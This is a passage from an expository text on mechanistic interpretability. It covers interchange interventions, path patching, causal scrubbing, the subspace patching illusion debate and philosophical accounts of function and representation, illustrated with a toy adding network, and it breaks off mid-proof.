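Almost all the scores for language models are below 100 percent, so the candidate algorithm is at best an approximation. A score of 91 percent for the position of the right option means that the algorithm correctly predicted the model's answer in 91 percent of the swaps. We can reasonably expect similar success on new questions of the same type, using the same layer and subspace. This is good evidence that the subspace usually acts as the position variable, at least for these questions.

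Networks that fail in different ways can have the same interchange intervention accuracy. Suppose an adding network uses L as i+j except when k is 0, when it ignores L and uses a second copy of the sum. With digits from 0 to 9, L's interchange intervention accuracy is about 91 percent. A network that made errors at random could have the same score. For the first network, the researcher can make the claim exact by adding "unless k is 0", but only after sorting the failures by type of input.

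Averages can also hide serious errors. *Causal Abstraction* describes a measure from Beckers and colleagues (2019) that uses the largest discrepancy instead of the average. In the network just described, a swap from (9,9,0) into (0,0,0) should give 18 but gives 0. By this worst-case measure, the algorithm describes the network very badly, even though it is right about 91 percent of the time. Someone who wants to know what a network usually does may still prefer the average, but ruling out a rare failure requires the worst case.

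The choice of pairs also affects the score. If the base and source have the same value for the variable in most pairs, a component can score well by having no effect. If the predicted answer is usually the source's own answer, swapping the whole vector will score well. A score is more informative when it is reported separately for pairs where the answer should change and pairs where it should stay the same. It is also more informative when the predicted answer often differs from both the base's and the source's, like the 14 in the adding network.

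Even at 100 percent, interchange intervention accuracy is also a weaker condition than causal abstraction. Causal abstraction requires every variable in the algorithm to match after the intervention, but accuracy measures only whether the final output matches. A researcher who aligns S with L and never looks for w has tested only part of the algorithm. The network might combine L with a component for k, or with separate components that add up to k, and the output would be the same.

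An approximate match is often most useful for comparing hypotheses or networks. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on a difficult set of sentence pairs against the same tree-shaped algorithm from logic. A version of BERT that got 88 percent of the pairs right partly matched the algorithm, while an older type of network that got 46 percent right showed no sign of the same structure. This supports the claim that BERT's internal structure is closer to the algorithm than the older network's is, but it doesn't establish that BERT follows the algorithm.

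## Carrying a value and computing it

A successful swap shows that later layers use a component's value as the candidate algorithm predicts, but not which component computed that value. Suppose a network adds three numbers, i, j and k. Unit L₁ in layer 1 computes i + j, unit L₂ in layer 2 copies L₁, and the network outputs L₂ + k. The table shows the effects of several interventions when the input is (1,3,5).

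| Intervention | L₁ | L₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Set L₁ to its value from (4,5,6) | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Set L₂ to its value from (4,5,6) | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Change i to 4 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Change i to 4 but hold L₁ at 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Change i to 4 but hold L₂ at 4 | 7 | 4 | 9 |

Both swaps give 14, and both units would pass the same test on every other pair of inputs. But only L₁ performs the addition. The last two rows show that L₂ stops responding to i when the experimenter holds L₁ fixed, while L₁ responds to i whatever happens to L₂.

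### What a claim about computing requires

To compute i+j, a component L must pass the swaps, and the value it carries must change with the sum but not with k. The sum must also reach the output through L, and L must not receive the finished sum from anything upstream. L₂ fails only because L₁ sends it the finished sum. This result depends on where the researcher draws the component's boundary, because a component made up of both layers would compute the sum.

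Trained networks also have components that carry an answer without computing it. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a small transformer on strings of algebra facts such as "kc = f", in which the letters change meaning from one string to the next. If the same fact had appeared earlier in the string, one attention head was mainly responsible for the right answer. Patching in its activations raised the answer's probability by 0.91 on average, while patching any other head raised it by no more than 0.08. But more than 97 percent of the time, this head promoted the letter it attended to, even when that letter was wrong. When the researchers inserted the false fact "kc = j", the head promoted both f and j. The head does not multiply k by c, although it may well help select which earlier fact to copy from.

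Swapping activations at each layer in turn still doesn't distinguish carrying a value from computing it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) swapped the whole residual stream at the position where a model predicts the next token. Swaps in layers 0 to 2 never changed the output to the source prompt's answer. At the best layer, they did so 92 to 98 percent of the time in models with more than 160 million parameters. This shows at roughly which layer the answer reaches that position, but an attention head might have moved it there from an earlier token, where other components had already computed it.

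### Path patching

Path patching changes what one component receives from another while the rest of the network stays as it was. Wang and colleagues used it to work out how the heads in their name-task circuit affect one another. To test whether a sender affects the output through a receiver, they did the following:

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the activations.
2. Run the base again with the sender at its source value and all other heads at their base values. Save the value that the receiver would now compute.
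3. Run the base a final time with the receiver at the saved value, and let everything after it compute as usual.

In the second step they let the MLPs respond, so the "connection" included routes through MLPs but not through other heads.

The method can distinguish networks that respond identically to an ordinary swap. The table shows three networks that contain both L₁ and L₂. The base is again (1,3,5) and the source is (4,5,6).

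| Output | Swap L₁ | Change only what L₁ sends to L₂ | Change only what L₁ sends to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₂ + k | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| L₁ + k | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| Average of L₁ and L₂, plus k | 14 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any number of paths. Their simplest example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running total. Written out in full, the output is

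f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. An experimenter can test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output by replacing x only in the f₀(x) that feeds into f₁. If the claim is right, the network's output won't change.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction, in which a model continues a repeated piece of text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the standard explanation, a head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" finds a token marked with the current one and copies it. They tested this explanation on a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. They scored each hypothesis from 0 percent, meaning that it does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter, to 100 percent, meaning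 that the loss is unchanged on every example.

The explanation implies that an induction head depends on only a few paths: the current token for its search, the marks left by the early head, and the token it copies. Keeping only these paths gave a score of 28.2 percent. Allowing more information from the relevant tokens through the first layer's heads raised the score to 48.6 percent. So the induction heads used much more of their input than the explanation suggested. Intervening only on the heads' outputs would not have shown this.

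Such scores need a sensible baseline. If changing the whole input makes the model perform very badly, even a poor hypothesis can look good by comparison. Path patching also shows only which routes matter, and as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, finding the parts of a network that matter does not show what those parts compute. To show that L₁ adds, an experimenter still has to vary i and j along their own routes and check that L₁ takes the values that addition would give.

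### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced a method for testing a whole explanation at once. The method treats an interpretation as a claim about which activations can be replaced without affecting the network's behavior. The experimenter makes all these replacements and checks whether the behavior stays the same.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example. If a unit only detects whether a number is even, then replacing its value on one even number with its value on another should make no difference. Geiger and colleagues describe the full procedure, which replaces the value on every connection in the network. Connections that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get their values from random inputs. The others get theirs from inputs for which the variable in question has the same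 value as it does for the base input.

Suppose the hypothesis is that L computes i+j, M carries k, the output is L+M, and nothing else matters. For the base (1,3,5), the test might run as follows:

1. For L, choose a random input with the same i+j, such as (0,4,11). For M, choose one with the same k, such as (7,2,5).
2. Work backward from L. Supply its i from another input in which i is 0, such as (0,7,2), and its j from one in which j is 4, such as (6,4,9). Supply anything else that feeds L from an unrelated input, such as (4,5,8).
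3. Run the network. If the hypothesis is right, L is 0+4 = 4, M is 5, and the output is still 9.

If L added all three numbers and the network returned L, the output would be 12, because k is 8 in the unrelated input. The test can also distinguish carrying from computing. Suppose a researcher claims that L₂ adds i and j directly and that L₁ is irrelevant. Scrubbing based on this claim would give L₂ the value that L₁ takes on (4,5,8), which is 9, and the output would be 14 instead of 9.

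In a real network, researchers usually compare the average loss before and after scrubbing. If the loss rises a lot, the hypothesis has left out or misdescribed something important. If it hardly changes, the hypothesis may still be wrong, because the loss may fall on some examples and rise on others, leaving the average about the same.

A hypothesis can also be too vague to fail a test. If it assigns a component a variable that differs for every input, no other input shares the base input's value, so the experimenter can't replace the component's activation with one from another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) deliberately uses such hypotheses to simplify its search, which only decides whether each path matters. More detailed hypotheses take a lot of computation to test because the number of paths can grow exponentially.

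Causal scrubbing also makes only replacements that should not change the answer. If a researcher added a useless unit to a correct hypothesis and claimed that it also carries i+j, the hypothesis could still pass. An interchange intervention would expose the mistake, because swapping that unit's value would not produce the predicted 14. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction.

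### A component that replays recorded values

The input-side relations are easiest to overlook when everything after a component works perfectly. Suppose an engineer runs the adding network on (1,3,5), (4,5,6) and (0,4,11), and records L's values of 4, 9 and 4. The engineer then replaces L with a device that ignores its input and plays back these three numbers. If the same inputs arrive in the same order, every activation and output is the same as before.

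Swapping the device's values among the three runs also works. Giving the first run the device's second value changes the output from 9 to 14, because later layers still use that value as i+j. But if an experimenter changes i to 4 in the first run, the device still supplies 4 and the network returns 9. A working L would have supplied 7, and the network would have returned 12.

The device would also fail a swap test on new inputs, since its values would no longer match the sums. But that would only show that something had gone wrong. Changing only i shows directly that the device doesn't respond to what it is supposed to add.

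In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) use a more extreme case, in which an entire run is a recording. They ask which computational properties could matter to consciousness, but their argument about mechanisms does not depend on that question. A single sequence of states is compatible with many mechanisms, so they require the system to respond in a characteristic way when someone changes its states. A recording would continue with its next stored value.

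### The subspace patching illusion

A harder case is one in which a direction responds to the input, the output responds to the direction, and the network still doesn't use it. It can arise when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If v is a direction of length 1, patching along it gives

h′ = h(b) + (v·h(s) − v·h(b)) v,

where h(b) and h(s) are the activations on the base and the source.

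Suppose a network has two units with activations (x, 0), and its output is the second unit's activation, so the output is 0 for every x. A researcher patches from x = 4 into x = 0 along the diagonal direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The activations change from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and the output becomes 2. The patch changes the output through the second unit, which stays at 0 in every normal run.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The diagonal combines two directions. The disconnected direction varies with the input but can't affect the output, while the dormant direction could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. The patch uses variation along the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one.

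Their own example adds a third unit. The activations are (x,0,x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. In normal runs the output is x, which comes from the third unit. The same diagonal patch changes the activations from (0,0,0) to (2,2,0), and the output becomes 4, as it would if x were 4. This works for any two values of x, so the diagonal would get a perfect score as the variable x.

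Holding the diagonal fixed also gives the wrong answer. If x rises from 0 to 4 while the experimenter keeps the diagonal at its old value, the activations become (2,−2,4) and the output stays at 0, so x seems to reach the output only through the diagonal. Changing one connection at a time avoids this mistake. The output stays at 0 if the new x reaches only the first unit or only the second, but becomes 4 if it reaches only the third. To find out whether a value reaches the output through a component, it is therefore best to test each path separately.

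Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. The model partly relies on a signal about which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this signal in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0) and another in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. The table shows how far each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name moved ahead on average.

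| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that Name Mover Heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

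The direction in the MLP had a sizable effect, but removing its disconnected part eliminated most of it. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same change. Patching the whole MLP, which includes the MLP direction, slightly helped the model. Makelov and colleagues also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the search did not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

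An MLP can have many such directions. This one has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. Patching the residual stream is safer because every update at a given token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch.

### The reply and later work

Geiger's group, which developed distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept that such patches occur but reject the word "illusion". In their view, the patches reveal ordinary facts about how representations are arranged. Inputs naturally cause some variation that later weights ignore, so a useful direction will often have a disconnected part.

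Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the third unit in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine route. If x is 1 and the source is 5, patching this unit makes the network output 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the unit's direction that the output weights ignore, the patched output was only 1.8, so the genuine route also looked like an illusion.

This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, the output is again 5. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion in this network, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the illusion larger. But rescaling also gives 5 for the diagonal, so this check doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one here. Patching the first two units in full is a better check. It gives (5,0,1) and leaves the output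 at 1, which shows that neither unit normally passes x on.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial. If its hidden layer were described in a rotated basis, the diagonal would be the genuine route and the other two directions would be the disconnected and dormant ones. They argue that this is less of a problem in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream.

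The second objection is that the direction in the MLP barely works. It switched only 4.2 percent of the answers, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any structure. They also consider the size of the lead a misleading measure, because it can shrink a lot without changing the answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half its lead is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably removes half the lead can matter even if changing the answer takes a few such components.

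Both groups got nearly the same results on the name task. Wu and colleagues measured an interchange intervention accuracy of 70 percent for the residual stream and 4 percent for the MLP. They disagree more about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The search trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so Wu and colleagues object that the direction may match only an algorithm that returns the source's answer. This is a fair criticism of the direction as an explanation, but it also supports the original warning that changing the answer isn't enough.

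Later work has not settled how common the problem is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) credits *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with showing that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those in normal runs, some of them harmless and some that activate hidden pathways. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks how far each patched activation is from normal ones and flags those that are far from normal and have a substantial effect.

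Checking only the size of a patch would miss the illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction never moves the activations farther than a full swap would, and recommends comparing the patch's effect with that of replacing the whole state. By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues endorse is slightly suspect, because patching it reduced the lead by 140.7 percent, while patching the whole residual stream reduced it by only 123.6 percent.

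Researchers can also look for directions without selecting them for their effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that vary almost independently of one another, and tests them in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. In the toy network, the first and third units always change together, so a method like this would probably keep them in the same subspace.

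### Several perturbations together

In the examples so far, one component performs the operation, but several components that support one another may perform it together. The mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues cite shows how to test for this. In 2016, Li and colleagues silenced one or both halves of the anterior lateral motor cortex, which holds a planned movement during a delay. Silencing one half during the delay can bias the animal's choice toward the silenced side, according to *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*. This shows that the area matters, but not how the two halves work together.

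Different arrangements predict different patterns of recovery after a brief silencing.

| Arrangement | Recovery after silencing one half | Recovery after silencing both |
|---|---|---|
| Each half keeps its own plan and cannot repair it | No | No |
| Each half needs the other to keep the plan | No | No |
| Each half can repair its own plan, or another area restores both | Yes | Yes |
| Either half can keep the plan and restore the other | Yes | No |

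The recovery after silencing one half rules out the first two rows. After silencing both halves, there was no recovery by the end of the delay, which rules out the third row.

*Light Up the Brain* describes another experiment in which silencing the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, almost abolished activity in this cortical area, and silencing the cortical area strongly reduced activity in the thalamus. The two seem to sustain each other's activity, so it would be misleading to say that either one holds the plan by itself.

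The signal about name order in GPT-2 also seems to come from a group of attention heads. Interchange intervention accuracy for this signal rose from about 11 percent just before layer 8 to about 69 percent just after it, and most of the increase came from that layer's attention heads. But when Wu and colleagues tested the heads one at a time, every score was 0. This means only that no head can change the answer by itself, so each may still contribute. The researchers then tested all the heads together, leaving out a different one each time. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the score most, yet these two heads together scored below 20 percent. The results support the claim that layer 8's attention heads jointly supply most of the signal, but not that any one of them computes it.

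## Whether performing requires more than a causal role

Interventions can show how a component responds to its inputs and how later layers respond to it. In everyday speech, performing a job usually means more than playing such a causal role. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function, and a heart that pumps weakly does that job badly. Philosophers disagree about what makes pumping the heart's function, and applying their accounts to a unit in a network can lead to different conclusions.

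### Four accounts of what a part does

In the adding network, a hidden unit L holds i+j and the output is L+k. All four accounts can support the claim that L adds i and j, but for different reasons.

Cummins (1975) argues in *Functional Analysis* that naming a part's function explains how the system containing the part can do something. He rejects the common assumption that it explains why the part is there. On his view, L has the function of adding i and j if its doing so helps explain the network's capacity to add three numbers. The capacity need not be useful. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive, Cummins says, enabling flight would still be a function of their wings. The part need not be indispensable either. The left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood even though the right one could normally manage alone. By the same reasoning, a unit that holds a second copy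 of i+j can have a function even if removing it changes nothing.

On selected-effect accounts, a part's function is whichever of its past effects explains why the part is there. (Cummins uses "selected-effects" more broadly, for any theory that counts only some of a part's effects as functions.) In a trained network, L would have the function of adding i and j if training gave L its present weights because adding i and j reduced the network's errors. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's related idea of a "task function", a robust behavior that selection or learning has stabilized.

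Cummins objects that natural selection can't explain why an organism has a particular part. The organism's genes determine which parts it has, regardless of what those parts do, and selection only removes unsuccessful genetic plans from the population. His examples include the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from freshwater protozoans but also occurs in marine species that have the opposite problem. This objection is weaker for networks. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the change would affect the error, so what L does helps determine its final weights. But a network's training history can be hard to interpret. Harding points out that language models go through pre-training and tuning with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as part of that history.

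The mechanist tradition, associated with Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, asks which parts belong to a mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organized to produce or maintain a phenomenon. Craver's criterion for membership is mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for some activity of the whole if

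1. it is a part of the whole,
2. some intervention on the component changes the activity of the whole, and
3. some intervention on the activity of the whole changes the component.

L meets all three conditions. Changing its value changes the total, and giving the network a different sum changes L. A unit that always holds 100 fails the third condition, and a unit with an outgoing weight of zero fails the second. However, a later unit that copies i+j from L would also meet all three conditions, so mutual manipulability identifies the parts of a mechanism but not the operation each part performs.

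James Woodward's interventionism is an account of causes, not functions. L is a cause of the output if some possible intervention on L would change the output, possibly while the experimenter holds other variables fixed. Holding other variables fixed allows the account to count backups as causes. In the network that uses the larger of two copies of i+j, each copy is a cause because changing it alters the output when the experimenter holds the other copy at zero. Woodward's account does not distinguish the effects that a part is there to produce from its other effects, so it treats L's contribution to the total and any side effect alike.

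Researchers who borrow terms from biology don't always choose between these accounts. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend studying networks with methods from the life sciences, and define a functionally relevant component as any unit or structure that "serves to achieve a specific function within a system". The definition usefully includes circuits and distributed representations as well as neurons, but leaves open what makes something a function.

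### Harding's conditions for representing a property

Many claims about components concern what they represent. Harding proposes that a component's activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

1. They bear information about the property.
2. The system uses this information to perform its task.
3. They could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and gives an experimental test for each. A successful probe is enough to show that a component bears information.

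An experimenter tests whether a model uses information about a property by reducing that information and leaving other properties alone, as Elazar and colleagues tried to do with BERT. Harding also requires the output to get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50 percent each, the model was probably using that information. If the result is 99 percent for "was" and 1 percent for "were", the output may be worse, but the change is unrelated to singular and plural.

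To illustrate the test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to a component that represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the component's activations so that they indicate a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the explanation is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

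The third condition needs a suitable notion of information. Goldstein and Levinstein note that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it really is so. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Harding instead uses mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about a property over many inputs:

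information = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known. A component can therefore be very informative overall and still be wrong on a particular input.

### A unit that is wrong once

Suppose L holds i+j for every pair of digits except 9 and 9, for which it holds 17. On (9,9,5), the network returns 22 instead of 23. If all pairs of digits are equally likely, L still carries 4.00 of the 4.03 bits of information about the sum. Setting L to 18 corrects the answer, so by Harding's test L misrepresents the sum on this input.

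The same test could also show that L's value of 17 is not a mistake. Suppose later layers add an extra 1 whenever i and j are both 9. The network then returns 23 without any intervention, and setting L to 18 makes it return 24, because the later layers treat 17 as 18 when both digits are 9.

But both tests assume that L's job is to hold i+j. Someone could instead say that its job is to hold

S* = i+j or 17, whichever is smaller.

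In the first network, this rule correctly predicts the output of every swap at L, while the rule i+j is right only 99 percent of the time because it fails whenever both source digits are 9. If L's role is to hold S*, L performs it perfectly. More generally, if a component's role is whatever it does, any apparent malfunction counts as correct performance of a slightly more complicated role.

Geiger and colleagues, a group that includes Harding, accept much of this argument in their paper on computational explanation. On their theory, a network that nearly follows a simple algorithm is, strictly speaking, implementing a different one that includes the exceptions. A component makes an error only if there is some reason to prefer the simpler, slightly inaccurate algorithm. They suggest two possible reasons. The larger system might tend to correct the wrong response, so that the simpler algorithm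 is an ideal toward which the system moves. Simpler algorithms may also generally lead to better predictions.

An experimenter could look for evidence of either. If training continues and L's value for 9 and 9 moves from 17 toward 18, that shows a tendency toward correction. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, that tendency is gone, unless some other part of the system corrects the answer. The experimenter can compare predictions by trying larger numbers, such as (12,9,5). L should hold 21 if the error at 9 and 9 is an isolated fault, but 17 if L can't exceed 17. In the second case, S* predicts L's behavior better, even though it might have looked like an excuse for L's mistake.

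Geiger and colleagues also emphasize new cases, using the example of a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two answers agree. If the child is using a general algorithm and can tell up from down, they should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness did so only within a limited domain, if at all. They cite work in which locating causal variables in language models helped predict the models' behavior on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a causal role is not enough when the aim is to predict behavior on new inputs or after further learning.

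Under this reply, malfunction depends partly on what a researcher wants to explain, which some people will find unsatisfying. A selected-effect account is meant to provide a more objective standard. On that account, 17 is an error because training shaped L to reduce errors, and 18 would have reduced them further. But this works only if the training data included 9 and 9. Otherwise, i+j and S* would have been equally successful throughout training, and L's history would give no reason to prefer one as its function.

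A real model shows that the simpler description isn't always better. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, which learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Suppose one of them responds to phones and to the word "phone". Its response to the labeled apple is a mistake if its role is to detect phones, but not if its role is to detect either phones or the word. The second description is more complicated, but it predicts the misclassification and the first doesn't. It may also be consistent with CLIP's training, because pictures of the written word "phone" probably often came with text about phones. The classification is still wrong for a user who wants to know what the object is.

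Yetman objects to including misrepresentation among the conditions. Yetman's own conditions are that the state carries information about the property, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behavior related to the property, and that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. Whether the behavior succeeds depends on both how accurate the representation is and how the system uses it. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on highways, while someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Similarly, a network that returns k−L will usually fail to add even if L is always right.

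So misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failure. But it doesn't follow that L is right about 9 and 9, and Harding says only that an incorrect representation will typically make performance worse. Yetman and Harding disagree mainly about whether something must be capable of error to count as a representation.

### A side effect that helps by accident

Now suppose L is always right but also feeds a unit, D, whose value is 0.4 when L is above 9 and 0 otherwise. The network adds D to the total and then rounds to the nearest whole number, so D never affects the answer. Training scored only the rounded answers and never changed D. Later, engineers compress the network to save memory and introduce a fault that lowers every total by 0.6 before rounding.

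| Input | Right answer | Compressed network | D set to 0 | D set to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,5,3) | 14 | 13.8, rounded to 14 | 13.4, rounded to 13 | 13.8, rounded to 14 |
| (1,3,5) | 9 | 8.4, rounded to 8 | 8.4, rounded to 8 | 8.8, rounded to 9 |

With digits from 0 to 9, the compressed network is right only when i+j is above 9, which is 45 percent of inputs. Setting D to 0 makes it wrong on all of those inputs. Few ablations have such a large effect, yet nobody designed D to offset the fault, and training never rewarded it for doing so.

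It is not clear whether Cummins would say that D has a function. He denies that every beneficial effect is a function. Adrenalin speeds up metabolism, which helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but he says this is not a function of secreting adrenalin. But he is arguing there against the view that functions are contributions to health and survival. An explanation of how the compressed network still gets 45 percent of its sums right has to mention D, so D seems to have a function relative to that capacity. It had none in the original network, which added just as well without it.

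Later use might also give D a function. Cummins imagines a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic in an ancient ruin and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. Telling the time may now be its function, but this doesn't explain how the stone got there. Similarly, if the engineers discovered what D does and decided to keep it, D may then have a function, but this wouldn't explain how D arose.

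Harding's conditions give a clearer result. The last column of the table is evidence that D does not represent a large sum, even though D carries information about whether i+j is above 9 and removing that information makes the network worse. If later layers used D as information about the size of i+j, a false value should usually do harm. On (1,3,5), setting D to 0.4 would falsely indicate a large sum, but it corrects the answer. The later layers only add 0.4, which would help on any input.

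### Which disagreements an experiment can settle

The accounts disagree about both units, and they call for different experiments.

| Account | Is L wrong to hold 17 for 9 and 9? | What is D's role in the compressed network? | Relevant experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins | Yes, if the capacity to be explained is correct addition; no, if it is giving the network's actual answers | Offsetting the fault, relative to the answers it gets right | Intervene on the finished network after choosing a capacity |
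| Selected effects | Yes, if training favored 18 | None that training gave it | Change the training |
| Mutual manipulability | No verdict | Part of the mechanism behind the right answers | Change the unit, then change the sum |
| Woodward | No verdict | A cause of the right answers | Change the unit |
| Harding | Yes, if setting L to 18 corrects the answer | It doesn't represent a large sum | Set the units to true and false values |

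Some of these disagreements don't depend on experimental results. For example, Cummins and Woodward could agree on the outcome of every intervention on D and still disagree about whether to call D's effect a function.

Selected-effect accounts add a claim about history that no experiment on the finished network could test. Suppose engineers trained a second network with the fault already present, and training built up D because it offset the fault, but happened to end with exactly the same weights as the first network. The two compressed networks would respond identically to every intervention. But on a selected-effect account, only the second network's D has the function of offsetting the fault.

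To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to intervene on training, for example by retraining each network from the same starting weights with D's connection to the output cut. D should then develop as before in the first network, because training never depended on its effect, but not in the second, because D can no longer reduce the error. This experiment requires the starting weights and the training data, which outside researchers often don't have. Without them, a researcher can show that D offsets the fault, but not that D developed because it offsets the fault.

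## When incompatible descriptions pass the same test

Two people can agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about a network's function because of its history. A more serious problem is that a single network might pass the intervention tests for two algorithms that contradict each other. If that happened easily, "L adds i and j" could be true of almost any L, and we would learn very little from L passing the test.

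Two papers from 2025 show that incompatible descriptions of a network can pass the same test. One proves that, if the alignment map is unrestricted, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for the task that is small enough to fit inside it. The other found tens of thousands of explanations for a network with six hidden neurons.

### Triviality arguments

Philosophers worried about this problem long before anyone ran an interchange intervention. According to an early theory, a physical system carries out a computation if someone can map its states onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. The best-known objections, which Geiger and colleagues recall in their paper on computational explanation, are the "triviality arguments" of Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992). Putnam and Searle argued that the theory restricts the mapping so little that nearly anything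 would count as computing nearly anything.

For example, suppose a rock in the sun warms from 10 degrees to 11 and then to 12. Someone could label the first temperature "the inputs are 1, 3 and 5", the second "the first two add up to 4" and the third "the total is 9". Under these labels, the rock goes through the steps of an addition in the right order, although nobody could use it to add.

The labels cover only what actually happened, and they apply to the rock as a whole. David Chalmers therefore proposed that a system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the corresponding way. The rock fails this requirement because it has no part for i that someone could change to 4 to get a total of 12. Tests that use interchange interventions have a similar requirement. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality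 argument because it applies even to tests that involve interventions.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the alignment map be any invertible function. For each layer, a function φ turns the activations into the same number of new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these to each variable of the algorithm. Swaps then work as in distributed alignment search, with φ and its inverse, φ⁻¹, in place of the rotation and its inverse. The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation.

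They prove that some φ makes the network match the algorithm on every such swap, as long as five conditions hold:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of all possible texts and of all images of a given size.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that would make the network give it.
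4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in a suitable order and at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The fifth condition limits what "any algorithm" means. The theorem implies that an adding network matches every algorithm for adding that fits, including those that add different numbers first, but it doesn't imply that the network multiplies.

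Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights satisfies the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore the rounding of numbers in a computer. This holds even though many layers replace negative values with zero, which could lose information. The third condition can fail because some language models have tokens that they can never rank first, but the paper cites evidence that this is rare in practice.

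### How the proof works

In effect, the proof uses the alignment map as a lookup table. Suppose the adding network takes three digits as input, so there are 1,000 possible inputs, and consider a layer with two units. We can number each input by its digits, so (1,3,5) is 135 and (4,5,6) is 456. Let φ translate the activations for (1,3,5) into the pair (135,135), those for (4,5,6) into (456,456), and so on. This is possible because no two inputs have the same activations. The first coordinate is for the variable S = i+j, and the second is spare.

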